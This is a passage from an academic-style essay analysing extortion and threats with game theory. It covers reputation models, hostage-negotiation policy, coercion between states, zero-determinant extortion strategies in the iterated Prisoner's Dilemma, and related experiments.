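| $2,500 | 3 | 0.2 |
| $5,000 | 1 | 0.1 |

The table assumes that later threateners ask for the same amount. Its last two columns are the reciprocals of Baumann's second and first ratios. They show that the conditions that make a threat attractive in a two-party encounter also mean that the target must give up more to build a reputation for refusing, and the threatener less to build one for punishing.

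A reputation is therefore worth building for a threatener who expects only one or two more targets, whereas a target needs to expect a long series of threats. A family that will face only one kidnapping cannot make up for what it loses by refusing, but a government that expects dozens might. Small demands are the hardest to resist. If each demand is for $500, Bob needs to deter more than nineteen threats to justify refusing, even though twenty payments of that size would cost him everything he has.

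The figure of nine assumes that Alice is sure to press. People in the experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues carried out 43 percent of defied threats. At that rate, refusing would cost Bob $3,300 more than paying on average, and deterring four threats would be enough to make up the difference. If the chance were below 10 percent, refusing would be cheaper on average even if it deterred nobody. But one refusal may not convince anyone. If three threateners had to press their buttons before the rest believed Bob, he would need to deter more than 27 threats.

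The calculation also assumes that Bob will still have money after his first refusal. In the original example he owns only $10,000, so once Alice has pressed the button he has nothing left for later threateners to demand. The calculation fits a target that recovers, such as a business with new revenue every month.

Swapping the roles in the chain-store model gives a similar result. Bob now faces a line of threateners who suspect he may be committed to refusing. Each has a machine that is certain to carry out the threat if he refuses. An ordinary Bob would still pay any of the last nine, because too few threateners would remain for him to recover the loss from refusing. His reputation can therefore protect him only in a longer line. By contrast, Alice, in the line of twenty targets, was still certain to press with four left.

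A target that expects many threats can also prepare for them. Baumann suggests building up resources that are useless to a threatener, such as knowledge, instead of money. If such a change cost Bob $3,000, it would be worth making only if it prevented more than three demands of $1,000. This is often better than building a reputation for refusing, since Bob doesn't have to suffer the threatened harm first.

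### Hostages and governments

Governments are among the few targets that can expect enough threats to make refusal worthwhile, and some have promised never to negotiate with hostage takers. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, modeled when a government would want to bind itself to such a policy.

The government first decides how much to spend on protection, which determines how likely an attempt to take hostages is to fail. The terrorists then decide whether to attack. If they attack, they may fail to take any hostages, take hostages and win concessions, or take hostages and get nothing. They attack if they expect to gain on average. In symbols, suppose they seize the hostages with probability *s* and the government then concedes with probability *c*. A concession is worth *V* to them, holding hostages without a concession is worth *h*, and a failed attempt is worth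 *f*. They attack if

*s*[*cV* + (1 − *c*)*h*] + (1 − *s*)*f* > 0.

If the terrorists believe a promise never to concede, *c* is zero and *V* drops out of the calculation. If *h* and *f* are both negative, nobody attacks. But Sandler and Arce note that a fanatical group may gain from publicity or martyrdom even without a concession. In that case the remaining terms can be positive, and the promise does not prevent the attack even if the group believes it.

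The government may also break its promise to refuse. It doesn't know in advance who the hostages will be, and if the terrorists capture someone important enough, refusing may be worse than conceding. Economists call a policy time-inconsistent if its maker will later want to abandon it. The United States and Israel both had a policy of not negotiating, but the Reagan administration traded arms for three hostages in 1985 and 1986, and Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren whom terrorists had seized at Maalot in 1974.

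If Bob expects a refusal to deter twelve later threats, refusing is worth $12,000 to him, and he will refuse a demand of $1,000 as long as the threatened harm is below $13,000. A threatener who understands this will look for something to threaten that Bob values at $50,000. Refusing only for the sake of reputation therefore protects a target against ordinary threats but encourages threateners to look for worse ones.

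Lapan and Sandler found that the policy works only if the government's promise to refuse is credible, the government is certain how much harm refusing will do, the terrorists gain nothing except from concessions, and protection is good enough to keep hostage-taking from succeeding. Sandler and Arce consider all four conditions doubtful in practice. They argue that a government would need something like a constitutional amendment, or a severe punishment for giving in, to stop it from breaking its promise.

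The four conditions are stricter than necessary for a policy that only aims to reduce hostage-taking. A credible refusal will still discourage terrorists who want concessions, even if others want publicity. The fourth condition is also an odd defence of refusal, since a government that can prevent every successful kidnapping has no demands to refuse.

A later model by the same two economists weakens the case for refusal further. In it, a government does not know how strong a terrorist group is and tries to judge this from the group's attacks. The government does better by surrendering to groups whose first attacks exceed a certain level than by never surrendering, although it sometimes misjudges a group and regrets it. The threatener in this model can wear the target down, so refusing may only delay a concession that the target will have to make anyway.

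### Weak states that refuse strong ones

States usually make compellent threats against much weaker opponents, yet these threats often fail. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) attributes these failures to the weaker state's concern for its reputation, since giving in to one demand may invite others.

If Bob expects that paying Alice will bring six further demands of $1,000 that a refusal would have prevented, the loss of reputation costs him $6,000, so he will pay her at most $4,000 to avoid losing $10,000. If he expects twelve further demands, he will pay her nothing, and she would have to give him more than $2,000 before he would make even a symbolic concession.

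In Sechser's model, a challenger who recognises these costs can offset them with a smaller demand or a side payment, and even a target that cares about its reputation will then give in. He argues that military strength makes challengers more likely to underestimate the costs and offer too little. His example is the crisis of 1939, when Finland refused Soviet demands for territory and was soon at war with its far larger neighbour.

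Side payments make sense between states, because a strip of land may be worth more to the challenger than what it gives in return, but they make little sense for an extortionist who only wants money. Someone like Alice can use only the advice to ask for less, which stops working once the target's expected loss of reputation is as large as the threatened harm.

The evidence on whether strong states do worse is hard to interpret. A critic writing on the Duck of Minerva blog noted that in one dataset of compellent threats, a state was more likely to succeed the less conventional military power it had relative to its opponent. The critic found this implausible and took it as a sign of a problem with the data, but it is roughly what one would expect from Sechser's argument. However, strong states may also make more ambitious demands, or may get the easy concessions without making threats, and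 either would produce the same pattern.

A target may also refuse because it doubts that complying will end the matter. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that a successful threat needs a believable promise of restraint towards those who comply, and that greater power makes the threat more credible but the promise less so. The article supports this with a survey experiment in which Americans considered a hypothetical dispute with China. A powerful state can try to build a reputation for restraint, but this helps less when there are many threateners, because a target that completely trusts one of them still doesn't know what the others will do.

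### When refusing uses up the means to refuse

Treisman thinks the case against giving in is greatly overstated, and he argues that facing several threateners can be a reason to give in to one of them. Pericles, in the same speech, advised the Athenians to abandon their land to the Spartans without a fight, because Athens's colonies would revolt if it had too few troops left to send against them. Machiavelli also warned rulers against yielding to threats, but he limited the warning to rulers with a single enemy and advised those with several to hand some possessions to one of them.

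In Treisman's model, a central state faces two challengers, one after the other. If the state's resources are unlimited, it may fight the first to convince the second that it is strong, as in the chain-store model. If its resources are limited, fighting may show resolve but leave the state so weak that the second challenger attacks. When the stakes are fixed, this happens if they are high or low. When the state can adjust the stakes, it happens if fighting uses up a lot of resources. Under these conditions even a highly resolved state would make concessions, so onlookers have no reason to take a concession as a sign of weakness.

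Treisman illustrates the argument with the British Empire and Spain under Philip IV. He thinks Britain slowed its decline by conceding selectively, while Spain hastened its own by fighting for its reputation regardless of the losses. The empires differed in many other ways, so two cases cannot establish a general rule. But the model shows a real gap in the argument for refusal, which assumes that a target can refuse the tenth threatener as easily as the first.

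How much this matters depends on what refusing involves. A shopkeeper who hires guards, or a state that has to send an army, uses up resources needed against the next threatener. Bob can refuse Alice and still be able to refuse again, because saying no uses up nothing, though he may suffer badly for it.

### Paying only some of the time

A target can also refuse often enough to make threats unprofitable without refusing every time. Some decision theorists recommend doing this by giving in at random with a fixed probability.

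In the two-party example, a threat that Alice is bound to carry out loses her money on average if Bob's chance of paying is below one third. In general the limit is *C*/(*C* + *D*), where *C* is the cost of carrying out the threat and *D* is the demand. If she demands $5,000, the threat loses her money only if he pays less than 9 percent of the time.

Paying some of the time is better than complete refusal when somebody threatens Bob anyway, perhaps by mistake. If he never pays, he loses $10,000. If he pays just under one third of the time, he loses about $7,000 on average, and a sensible threatener still has no reason to approach him. The policy is most useful against threats that are expensive to carry out. If pressing the button cost Alice $5,000, Bob could pay up to 83 percent of the time and lose only about $2,500 on average.

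The threatener has to know Bob's policy, and onlookers cannot easily learn it from his record. One payment disproves a claim that he never pays, but onlookers would need to see more than a hundred encounters to tell a target who pays 30 percent of the time from one who pays 40 percent. Bob would have to let others verify how he chooses, for example by drawing lots in public, and then stick to the result when it means losing $10,000.

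The policy also works only on people who threaten because they expect payment. Refusing to move out of the way does not make rocks less likely to fall. Refusing to pay a mortgage does not discourage lenders from repossessing the house, because they want their money back and would repossess even if it deterred nobody else from defaulting. Nor does the policy stop someone who enjoys doing harm, or someone who committed to the threat without considering how Bob would respond. Whether Bob should ignore commitments of this last kind is disputed, because he and the threatener have the same reason to commit without considering what the other will do.

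Bob also has to know the payoffs to calculate the limit correctly. If he thinks that pressing costs Alice $500 and it actually costs her $50, the limit is about 5 percent, and a policy of paying 30 percent of the time invites her to threaten him. This problem is worse with many threateners, because their costs will differ and Bob may not know each person's cost. To discourage all of them, he has to set his rate for the one with the lowest cost. That cost is likely to be lower in a larger group, so the rate he can safely set gets closer to zero as the group grows.

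Bluffing makes this worse. If Alice loses nothing by backing down after a refusal, she has a reason to make the threat unless refusal is certain.

Even if Bob refuses every threat, his policy may fail if Alice has other targets to impress. The same is true for the shopkeeper who never pays. Bob's best hope is then that the other targets will not pay either.

### When both sides have a reputation to protect

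With many threateners and many targets, people on both sides may want to look committed. A starting point is Kreps and Wilson's second model, in which one threatener, Alice, and one target, Bob, meet repeatedly and each suspects that the other may be committed. If Bob isn't committed, he can start paying, or refuse once more in the hope that Alice is about to back down. If Alice isn't committed, she can back down for good or press again. Each gives up with a probability just high enough to keep the other willing to continue. The longer the contest lasts, the more each believes that the other will never give up.

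This resembles what game theorists call a war of attrition, in which both sides take losses for as long as they continue and the one that lasts longer wins. Kreps and Wilson solve a version in which encounters follow each other so quickly that time is effectively continuous. They do not work through Alice's case, but their formulas apply to it and again give the numbers nine and one half.

Suppose *t* encounters remain and *t* is large. Another round of fighting costs Bob $9,000 more than paying, but if Alice gives up he saves $1,000 in each remaining encounter. He is therefore indifferent about continuing only if her chance of giving up in the next encounter is 9/*t*. A round costs Alice $500, and if Bob gives up she gains $1,000 in each remaining encounter, so she is indifferent only if his chance of giving up is 0.5/*t*.

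Alice is therefore eighteen times as likely as Bob to give up at any moment. This sounds bad for her, but it means that her reputation grows much faster each time she presses the button, because an ordinary Alice would so often have stopped. If *p* is the initial probability that she is committed and *q* is the probability that he is, the two are evenly matched only if

*p* = *q*¹⁸.

If *p* is 0.002, *q* would have to be about 0.71. If *q* is also 0.002, there is hardly any fight, and Bob pays at the first demand 99.7 percent of the time.

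The ratio of eighteen comes from dividing the $9,000 that a round of fighting costs Bob, beyond what he would lose by paying, by the $500 it costs Alice. Slantchev argued that a threat can be credible even if carrying it out hurts the threatener more than the target, and that holds in a single crisis with known payoffs. But in a contest to outlast the other side, the relative size of the losses largely decides who wins, and here it overwhelmingly favours Alice.

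This result applies when a threatener and a target both expect to keep meeting. Kreps and Wilson stress that both sides fight hard only if both have a lasting stake in their reputations. If Bob faces a series of threateners who each approach him only once and don't plan to threaten anyone else, he has good reason to fight for a reputation and they have little. That supports refusal when there is a single target. If the threateners go on to threaten others, they have a lasting stake too, and a target needs a much stronger reputation than theirs to hold out.

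In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Bargaining with Reputations*, Rosenthal and Landau (1979) studied a large population in which players are matched at random. All a player knows about each opponent is a reputation, a single number that summarises the opponent's past behaviour. Rosenthal and Landau compare "customs", which are rules for choosing a move based on these reputations.

Extortion could follow a custom in which whoever has the softer reputation gives way. Everyone could then usually tell in advance who would yield, and threateners would carry out threats mainly when they and their targets had equally tough records. Some targets would pay regularly while others never did, so no single policy would be best for the whole population. Under a different custom, such as targets always giving way to threateners, a tough record would not help a target. This fits Armstrong's guess that several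 patterns of behaviour could be stable when there are many threateners and many targets. It also means that the numbers of threateners and targets are not enough to predict which pattern will appear.

A single score also leaves out a lot. A threatener could score as dangerous by punishing people who were easy to punish, and a target who had refused ten bluffs would have the same score as one who had refused ten real threats and been punished for it.

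In Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation*, two parties bargain, and each may be an obstinate type that never changes its demand. Ordinary bargainers imitate the obstinate ones, and the result is again a war of attrition, with wasteful delay. Atakan and Ekmekci's *Bargaining and Reputation in Search Markets* (2014) places such bargainers in a large market where firms and workers meet in pairs and can leave to look for someone else. It describes an equilibrium with long delays in which some negotiations break down. Obstinate types affect bargaining in this equilibrium even if they are a negligible share of the market.

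Atakan and Ekmekci find that if firms and workers enter the market in equal numbers, both sides build reputations, which causes delay and waste. If the numbers are sufficiently unequal, only one side's reputation matters, and the obstinate types on that side set the terms. In a 2010 version of the work, they also report that the amount of waste depends on what the obstinate types demand, not on how common they are. Being able to return to the market increases the waste, although it might be expected to help people avoid stubborn partners.

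For extortion, this suggests that roughly equal numbers of threateners and targets would produce many standoffs, some ending in harm. If threateners greatly outnumbered targets, the targets' reputation would probably be decisive, because the scarcer side is usually in the stronger position. The case for refusal would then apply to a group of targets as well as to a single one.

The comparison has a serious weakness, however. Firms and workers want to find each other, while targets would rather not meet a threatener. A worker who walks away from a stubborn employer can look for another job, but if Bob walks away from Alice, she can still press the button. Scarcity therefore gives targets much less bargaining power than it gives workers, and may only mean that more threateners pursue each target.

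## The view that large populations select against extortion

The models of reputation assume that threateners and targets work out what is best for them. In evolutionary game theory, each agent instead follows a fixed rule of behaviour, called a strategy. Strategies that earn more become more common, either because their users have more offspring or because others copy them, so a strategy can spread without anyone understanding why it works.

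As a strategy spreads, its users meet each other more often, so a strategy that does well only against other strategies loses its advantage as it becomes common. In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) conclude that a strategy also has to play well against itself. Extortionists do poorly when they have only each other to extort.

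### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Most research on this question uses a game called the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a simple version, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other 3, so each earns 2 if both cooperate and nothing if neither does. In a single round, each player does better by refusing to cooperate (defecting), whatever the other does. When the same two people play many rounds, each can make cooperation depend on how the other has behaved.

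Game theorists generally assumed that no simple strategy could force an opponent to accept an unfair split. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that such strategies exist and that they require a player to remember only the previous round. If a player's surplus is the amount it earns per round above what mutual defection would bring, an extortion strategy enforces the relation

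own surplus = χ × the other player's surplus,

where χ (the Greek letter chi) is a number above 1 that the extortioner chooses.

Suppose the extortioner chooses χ = 2. It can enforce this by cooperating with probability 5/7 after the other player cooperates and never cooperating after the other player defects. Against someone who always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 5/7 of the rounds. The cooperator gains 3 in those rounds and loses 1 in every round, so it averages 15/7 − 1 = 8/7, or about 1.14 per round. The extortioner gains 3 in every round and loses 1 in 5/7 of them, so it averages 16/7, or about 2.29 per round, exactly twice as much.

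If the other player cooperated only half the time, the extortioner would also cooperate half as often. Both surpluses would halve, so the ratio would still be 2. The other player can't change the ratio and earns most by cooperating in every round, even though this helps the extortioner more.

An extortioner gains little by demanding more. Raising χ from 2 to 10 would increase its earnings against a full cooperator from 2.29 to 2.58, but it would leave the cooperator with 0.26, and the cooperator would then have little reason to keep cooperating.

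Press and Dyson simulated an opponent who kept making small changes that raised its own score and ignored the extortioner's. With χ at 5, the extortioner reached its highest possible score in all ten runs they plotted. An opponent who realises that the extortioner might change her strategy can instead hold out for a better split, though this lowers both players' scores. Press and Dyson point out that holding out is futile if the extortioner has fixed her strategy and left, which commits her in the same way as Alice's machine.

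### When extortioners meet each other

An extortioner does very well against one adaptable opponent. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013) examines what happens in a population where anyone can copy the extortioner. If two extortioners with χ = 2 meet, each one's surplus must be twice the other's, which is possible only if both are zero. Each cooperates 5/7 as often as the other, so cooperation between them dies out.

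Hilbe and colleagues compared extortion with four well-known strategies. One always cooperates, and another always defects. Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move, and win-stay lose-shift cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round. They found no Nash equilibrium that includes extortion, which means that in any mixture of the five strategies containing extortioners, some player could earn more by switching strategies.

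In a population of extortioners, for example, everyone earns nothing, while a lone cooperator would earn 1.14 from each of them. If cooperation and extortion were the only strategies, they could coexist, with one extortioner for every four cooperators when χ is 2. Each would earn about 1.83 per round. But a defector who joined them would earn 2.4, so this mixture does not last either.

Win-stay lose-shift displaces extortion in a large population, even though it loses every match against an extortioner. With an extortion factor of χ = 2, the extortioner earns 0.84 per round and the win-stay lose-shift player earns 0.42. But two win-stay lose-shift players earn 2 each per round when they meet, while two extortioners earn nothing.

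Adami and Hintze found the same pattern for a related strategy that fixes its opponent's score instead of the ratio. They used payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. Their example strategy averaged about 2.45 against win-stay lose-shift, which averaged 2 in return. But it averaged only 2 against itself, while win-stay lose-shift players earned 3 from each other. In competition with win-stay lose-shift, it went extinct whatever the starting shares, and simulations with 1,024 agents gave similar results.

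### Why small populations are different

In a very small population, an extortioner's advantage over its opponent can outweigh its poor earnings against other extortioners. The table shows what happens when one win-stay lose-shift player joins a population of extortioners with χ = 2 and everyone plays everyone else. Each amount is a player's average earnings per round, summed over all its opponents.

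| Size of population | Win-stay lose-shift player | Each extortioner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 1.26 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 3.79 | 0.84 |

A single win-stay lose-shift player in a population of extortioners earns half as much from each match as its opponent does. But it earns this from every extortioner it plays, while each extortioner can exploit only the newcomer. The newcomer therefore earns more overall in a population as small as four. Hilbe and colleagues show that win-stay lose-shift always earns more than extortion if the population is larger than 1 + χ, where χ is the ratio of the extortioner's payoff to the newcomer's in a match (2 in this example). Extortioners that demand a larger share can therefore persist in somewhat larger populations.

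Selection depends on how much a player earns relative to the others. In a population of two, an extortioner that earns 0.84 looks successful because the only other player earns 0.42, although both could have earned 2. Hurting one opponent helps the extortioner if that opponent is its only competitor. In a population of a thousand, hurting one opponent barely changes the extortioner's standing, and the cooperation it loses matters much more.

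Hilbe and colleagues also ran simulations in which new strategies could be any rule based on the previous round. They counted a type of strategy as favoured if the population spent more time near it than chance would predict. With their payoffs, extortion was favoured only in populations of up to about ten. That limit would change with other assumptions, but they report that the general pattern does not depend on the exact benefits and costs or on how strongly players prefer to copy those who earn more. Average earnings also rose with population size.

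Even in a large population, extortion can help cooperation to start. Win-stay lose-shift has trouble entering a population of defectors, because it cooperates with a defector every other round and gets nothing back. An extortioner never cooperates with a defector, so it does no worse than the defectors around it and can become common by chance. Once extortioners have replaced most of the defectors, win-stay lose-shift can take over. Tit-for-tat can play the same role as the extortioners.

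These results concern the number of people who might copy one another, but each match still has two players. Extortioners face a separate difficulty when more players take part in the same game. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* extends the theory to groups whose members contribute to a common fund. In larger groups, it is harder for one player to enforce a fixed ratio between its own surplus and everyone else's.

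### Strategies that accept the smaller share

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that evolution favours generous strategies, which are nearly the reverse of extortion. An extortioner takes the larger share of any gain over mutual defection, while a generous player accepts the larger share of any loss compared with mutual cooperation. If the generous player's opponent always cooperates, neither loses anything.

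In the simple game, mutual cooperation earns each player 2 per round. Suppose a generous player accepts a shortfall from that payoff five-thirds as large as the other player's. Against a constant defector, the generous player would lose about 0.22 per round, while the defector would earn about 0.67. The defector earns more than its opponent, but it would have earned three times as much by cooperating. Generous players also earn much more from each other than the defector earns from them, so it has trouble spreading among them.

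Generosity has a limit that depends on the size of the population. Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy robust if no newcomer has more than a 1 in *N* chance of replacing it, where *N* is the population size. That is the chance a newcomer would have if strategies made no difference. When earnings have only a weak effect on who copies whom, a generous strategy of this kind is robust if its loss is no more than

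(2*N* − 1)/(*N* + 1)

times its opponent's. With three players it can accept a loss 1.25 times as large, with ten players 1.73 times, and in a very large population almost twice as large. So even in a large population, successful players do not tolerate unlimited exploitation.

Stewart and Plotkin started simulated populations of 100 with extortion strategies, and the populations evolved towards generosity. When they allowed every strategy based on the previous round, all but very small populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as chance would predict. In the smallest populations, extortioners were abundant and generous players almost absent, as Hilbe and colleagues would expect.

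### Extortioners who spare each other

The case that large populations select against extortion is much weaker if extortioners can avoid exploiting each other. Adami and Hintze considered players who recognise each other by a tag and cooperate among themselves, but use their coercive strategy on everyone else. Against constant defectors, these players take over if they start as more than 20 percent of the population. Adami and Hintze expect the advantage to be short-lived, because outsiders can evolve to imitate the tag.

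Players can also recognise each other from their moves. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament with 204 strategies, which used the same payoffs as Adami and Hintze. It measures how close each strategy's behaviour came to extortion against each opponent. The table shows some of the results.

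| Strategy | Rank by score | Score per round | Matches won | Rounds in which both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring evolved strategy | 1 | 2.94 | 23% | 9% |
| A generous strategy | 31 | 2.72 | 0% | 8% |
| Tit-for-tat | 69 | 2.64 | 0% | 16% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 88 | 2.62 | 10% | 12% |
| Extortion with χ = 2 | 200 | 1.82 | 85% | 65% |
| Always defect | 203 | 1.81 | 93% | 80% |

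The extortioner won 85 percent of its matches but finished fifth from last. The best strategies, which computer programs had trained to maximise their score, still extorted weak opponents but cooperated with strong ones. When Knight and colleagues simulated an evolving population of the strategies, the highest scorers were the ones that survived.

An earlier study by much the same team, *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018), compared 164 strategies in finite populations. The strategies that best resisted invasion used a "handshake", a pattern of moves, to recognise their own kind.

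These findings support only the narrower claim that selection works against extortion that does not distinguish between opponents. A population can still contain much extortion if its members can tell who will give way, and a criminal group whose members leave each other alone avoids part of the problem that defeats simple extortioners. The results also depend on which strategies take part. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that did well in every kind of tournament.

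### Copying neighbours or thinking for oneself

In most of these models, any player can meet any other. *Evolution of extortion in structured populations* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) instead models cooperators, defectors and extortioners on networks where each player interacts only with its neighbours. When players copied successful neighbours, extortion did as badly as in other large populations.

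Extortion survived, however, when players chose the strategy that would serve them best against their current neighbours, even if nobody nearby was using it. Extortion also helped cooperation survive. Without extortioners, cooperators died out once the benefit of cooperation reached 1.09 and its cost 0.09. With them, some cooperators survived even when the benefit was close to 2 and the cost close to 1, provided χ was not too large.

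This happens because cooperating is a poor choice next to defectors but can be the best choice next to extortioners, who return some cooperation. Without defectors, the players settle into a checkerboard pattern, with extortioners next to cooperators and away from each other. Defectors break up this pattern, but extortioners later reappear among them by chance and cooperation starts again.

Whether large populations eliminate extortion depends partly on how their members choose what to do. The view that they do is more convincing for bacteria, or for habits that people pick up without much thought, than for a racketeer who works out which shops on a street will pay. Hilbe and colleagues found that extortion can also last when the two sides belong to different populations, one of which changes more slowly.

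### An experiment with people

Press and Dyson expected that an opponent who cares only about their own earnings would give in to extortion. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested whether people give in. Sixty first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against a computer program. They did not know how long the game would last, and the instructions did not say whether the opponent was a person or a program.

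Each player earned 30 cents in a round when both cooperated and 10 cents when both defected. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 50 cents and the cooperator nothing. Two programs used extortion, one with χ at 3 and the other at 1.5, and two were generous to matching degrees. All four gave the students a financial reason to cooperate in every round. The table compares each program's earnings with its long-run earnings against someone who always cooperated, as given by Press and Dyson's formulas.

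| Program | Earnings per round if the other player always cooperates | Actual earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 37.3 cents | 19.2 cents |
| Mild extortion | 33.1 cents | 20.8 cents |
| Mild generosity | 30 cents | 23.5 cents |
| Strong generosity | 30 cents | 23.7 cents |

The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played against, as the theory predicts. But they earned less than the generous programs, because students cooperated with them in only 34 percent of rounds, compared with 68 percent for the generous programs. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53 percent in the first ten rounds to 76 percent in the last ten. With the extortionate programs it rose from 30 to 40 percent, which could have been chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students who played against extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one of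 the 30 who played against generous programs.

Refusal hurt the students too. With the strong extortioner, cooperating in 10 percent fewer rounds reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents per round and the student's own by 1.1 cents. These students made about €7.65 on average from the game itself, and would have made about €11.50 if they had always cooperated.

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski interpret this as costly punishment, and more than half of the participants said that they cared about equality. That is probably part of the explanation, but a simpler habit of mostly returning like for like may account for much of the result. Students cooperated 81 percent of the time after the program had cooperated and 22 percent of the time after it had defected. The extortionate programs opened by defecting and never cooperated after both players had defected, so students with this habit would have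 cooperated less with them, even without noticing that the split was unfair. The students may also have had too little time to learn that cooperating would earn them more, although they did learn this with the generous programs, which were just as complicated.

The experiment gives a reason, unrelated to population size, to doubt that extortion is profitable. No student could copy anyone, and the programs never met each other. Extortion failed because its targets did not give way as the theory predicted. Their refusal could not change the programs, which never adapted, but human extortioners may be stubborn too. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, observed that people who behaved like extortioners did not become more cooperative when their partners punished them. These players earned less than generous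 ones in the game and came out ahead only because of a €10 bonus for outcompeting others. Such a bonus has much the same effect as a very small population, because it rewards doing better than a rival even when both do badly.

Other experiments have found conditions under which people can profit from extortion, so the 2014 experiment does not prove that people always defeat it. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, report that people try to extort each other but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players had more power than their partners. In one treatment, powerful players who used extortion earned 27.1 cents and those who did not earned 22.1, while the partners of extortioners earned 16.1. The title of *Extortion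 outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) also contradicts the result from Kiel and Hamburg.

### Is this really extortion?

The main objection to applying this research to threats is that the players in these games don't make any threats. An extortion strategy is a rule for taking the larger share of what two players produce together. The extortioner does not announce a demand, and the other player may never realise that the extortioner is following a rule. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski themselves call this an implicit form of extortion, in contrast to ordinary extortion, which uses open threats.

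The extortionate strategy also leaves the other player better off than mutual defection would. Someone who always cooperates with an extortioner earns 1.14 in the simple game and would earn nothing if both defected. If mutual defection is the default, the strategy is closer to what Armstrong calls brinksmanship. It isn't extortion in Baumann's sense, because the extortioner does not threaten to make anyone worse off than the default. Armstrong also expected brinksmanship to fail in front of a large audience, but his reason was the threatener's reputation, and players in the evolutionary models have no reputations.

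In the models, the extortioner punishes by withholding cooperation, which saves it 1 in that round, whereas Alice has to pay to press her button. The models therefore leave out the question of whether a threat is credible. They also give both players the same moves, so a target can retaliate by defecting. In the Kiel and Hamburg experiment, a student who refused to cooperate made the strong extortioner lose more than twice as much as he lost himself. Bob, by contrast, loses $10,000 if he refuses to pay, while Alice loses at most $500.

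These differences can reverse the result. Suppose everyone in a large population has a button like Alice's, demands $1,000 from each person they meet, presses the button if refused, and pays when someone else makes the same demand. When two such people meet, each pays the other $1,000, so neither gains or loses. Anyone who stopped making demands would lose $1,000 in each encounter, and anyone who stopped paying would save $1,000 but lose $10,000. Extortion therefore does not die out, even though extortioners meet only each other. Two extortioners in the Prisoner's Dilemma do badly because neither gives way and they lose the gains from cooperation, whereas these people both give way and their payments cancel out.

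This population is vulnerable because nobody ever refuses, so bluffers, who would not press the button, do as well as people who would. The number of bluffers can grow by chance without anyone noticing. Once they make up more than 90 percent of the population, the risk of harm from refusing falls below 0.1, the ratio of the demand to the harm, and people who refuse start to do better than those who pay.

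## Whether one encounter changes what others expect

Bluffers can go unnoticed in that population, but both reputation arguments assume that people learn from each other's encounters. Alice presses her button on one target to frighten the next, and Bob refuses one threatener to discourage the others. Either strategy can succeed only if those other people hear about the encounter, believe what they hear, and think it bears on their own case.

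Limited publicity hurts Bob far more than Alice. Suppose each has nineteen encounters still to come, and that every later target who hears that Alice carried out her threat pays her, every later threatener who hears that Bob refused leaves him alone, and nobody else changes their mind. Carrying out the threat costs Alice $500 and each payment brings her $1,000, so she breaks even if each later target has a 2.6 percent chance of hearing. Bob has to deter nine threats to make up for refusing, so he breaks even only if each later threatener has a 47 percent chance of hearing.

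The parties also influence what others hear about an encounter. A racketeer wants everyone to know about the shop he burned, but wants to hide that he spared another. A company that refused to pay a ransom may announce it, while one that paid has good reason to keep quiet.

### Records that people can edit

Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, studied a very large population whose members meet in random pairs each period and play a game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player's action leaves a signal on that player's record. The next partner sees the record but not how long the player has been playing. A fixed share of members leaves after each period, and newcomers replace them. Before meeting a new partner, members can delete signals from their own records in one version of the model and add invented ones in another.

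If members can delete signals and stay long enough, they almost never cooperate. A player can always delete the newest signal and keep his old record, so his prospects never get worse. He therefore cooperates only when it improves his prospects, and there is a limit to how much they can improve.

In the simple Prisoner's Dilemma above, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 per round, and his average payoff must lie between 0 and 3. Suppose he values each round at 90 percent of the one before. He will then cooperate only if doing so raises his future average by at least one ninth, enough to make up for the 1 he loses now. That average can rise by at most 3 in total, so he cooperates in at most 27 rounds on average, however long he stays. If members stay for 1,000 rounds on average, they cooperate at most 2.7 percent of the time.

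Letting players add signals to their own records has the same effect for a different reason. A player can invent today any record he would have tomorrow, so his prospects never improve, and he cooperates only to keep them from falling. If the signals are noisy, his prospects sometimes fall even when he cooperates, and there is a limit to how far they can fall. But if the signals are perfectly accurate, everyone can cooperate with partners whose records are clean, because a player who defects cannot remove the evidence.

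These games contain no threats, so they are only a rough guide to extortion. But carrying out a threat is like cooperating in that it harms the threatener now and benefits her only through its effect on others. If Alice can hide her failures, she can back down after a refusal without hurting her reputation. She would then carry out the threat only if another example made later targets more willing to pay, which stops being true once they all pay. If she can exaggerate but people reliably hear when she backs down, she still has a reason to carry it out. Being able to hide failures therefore weakens a threatener's credibility more than being able to exaggerate.

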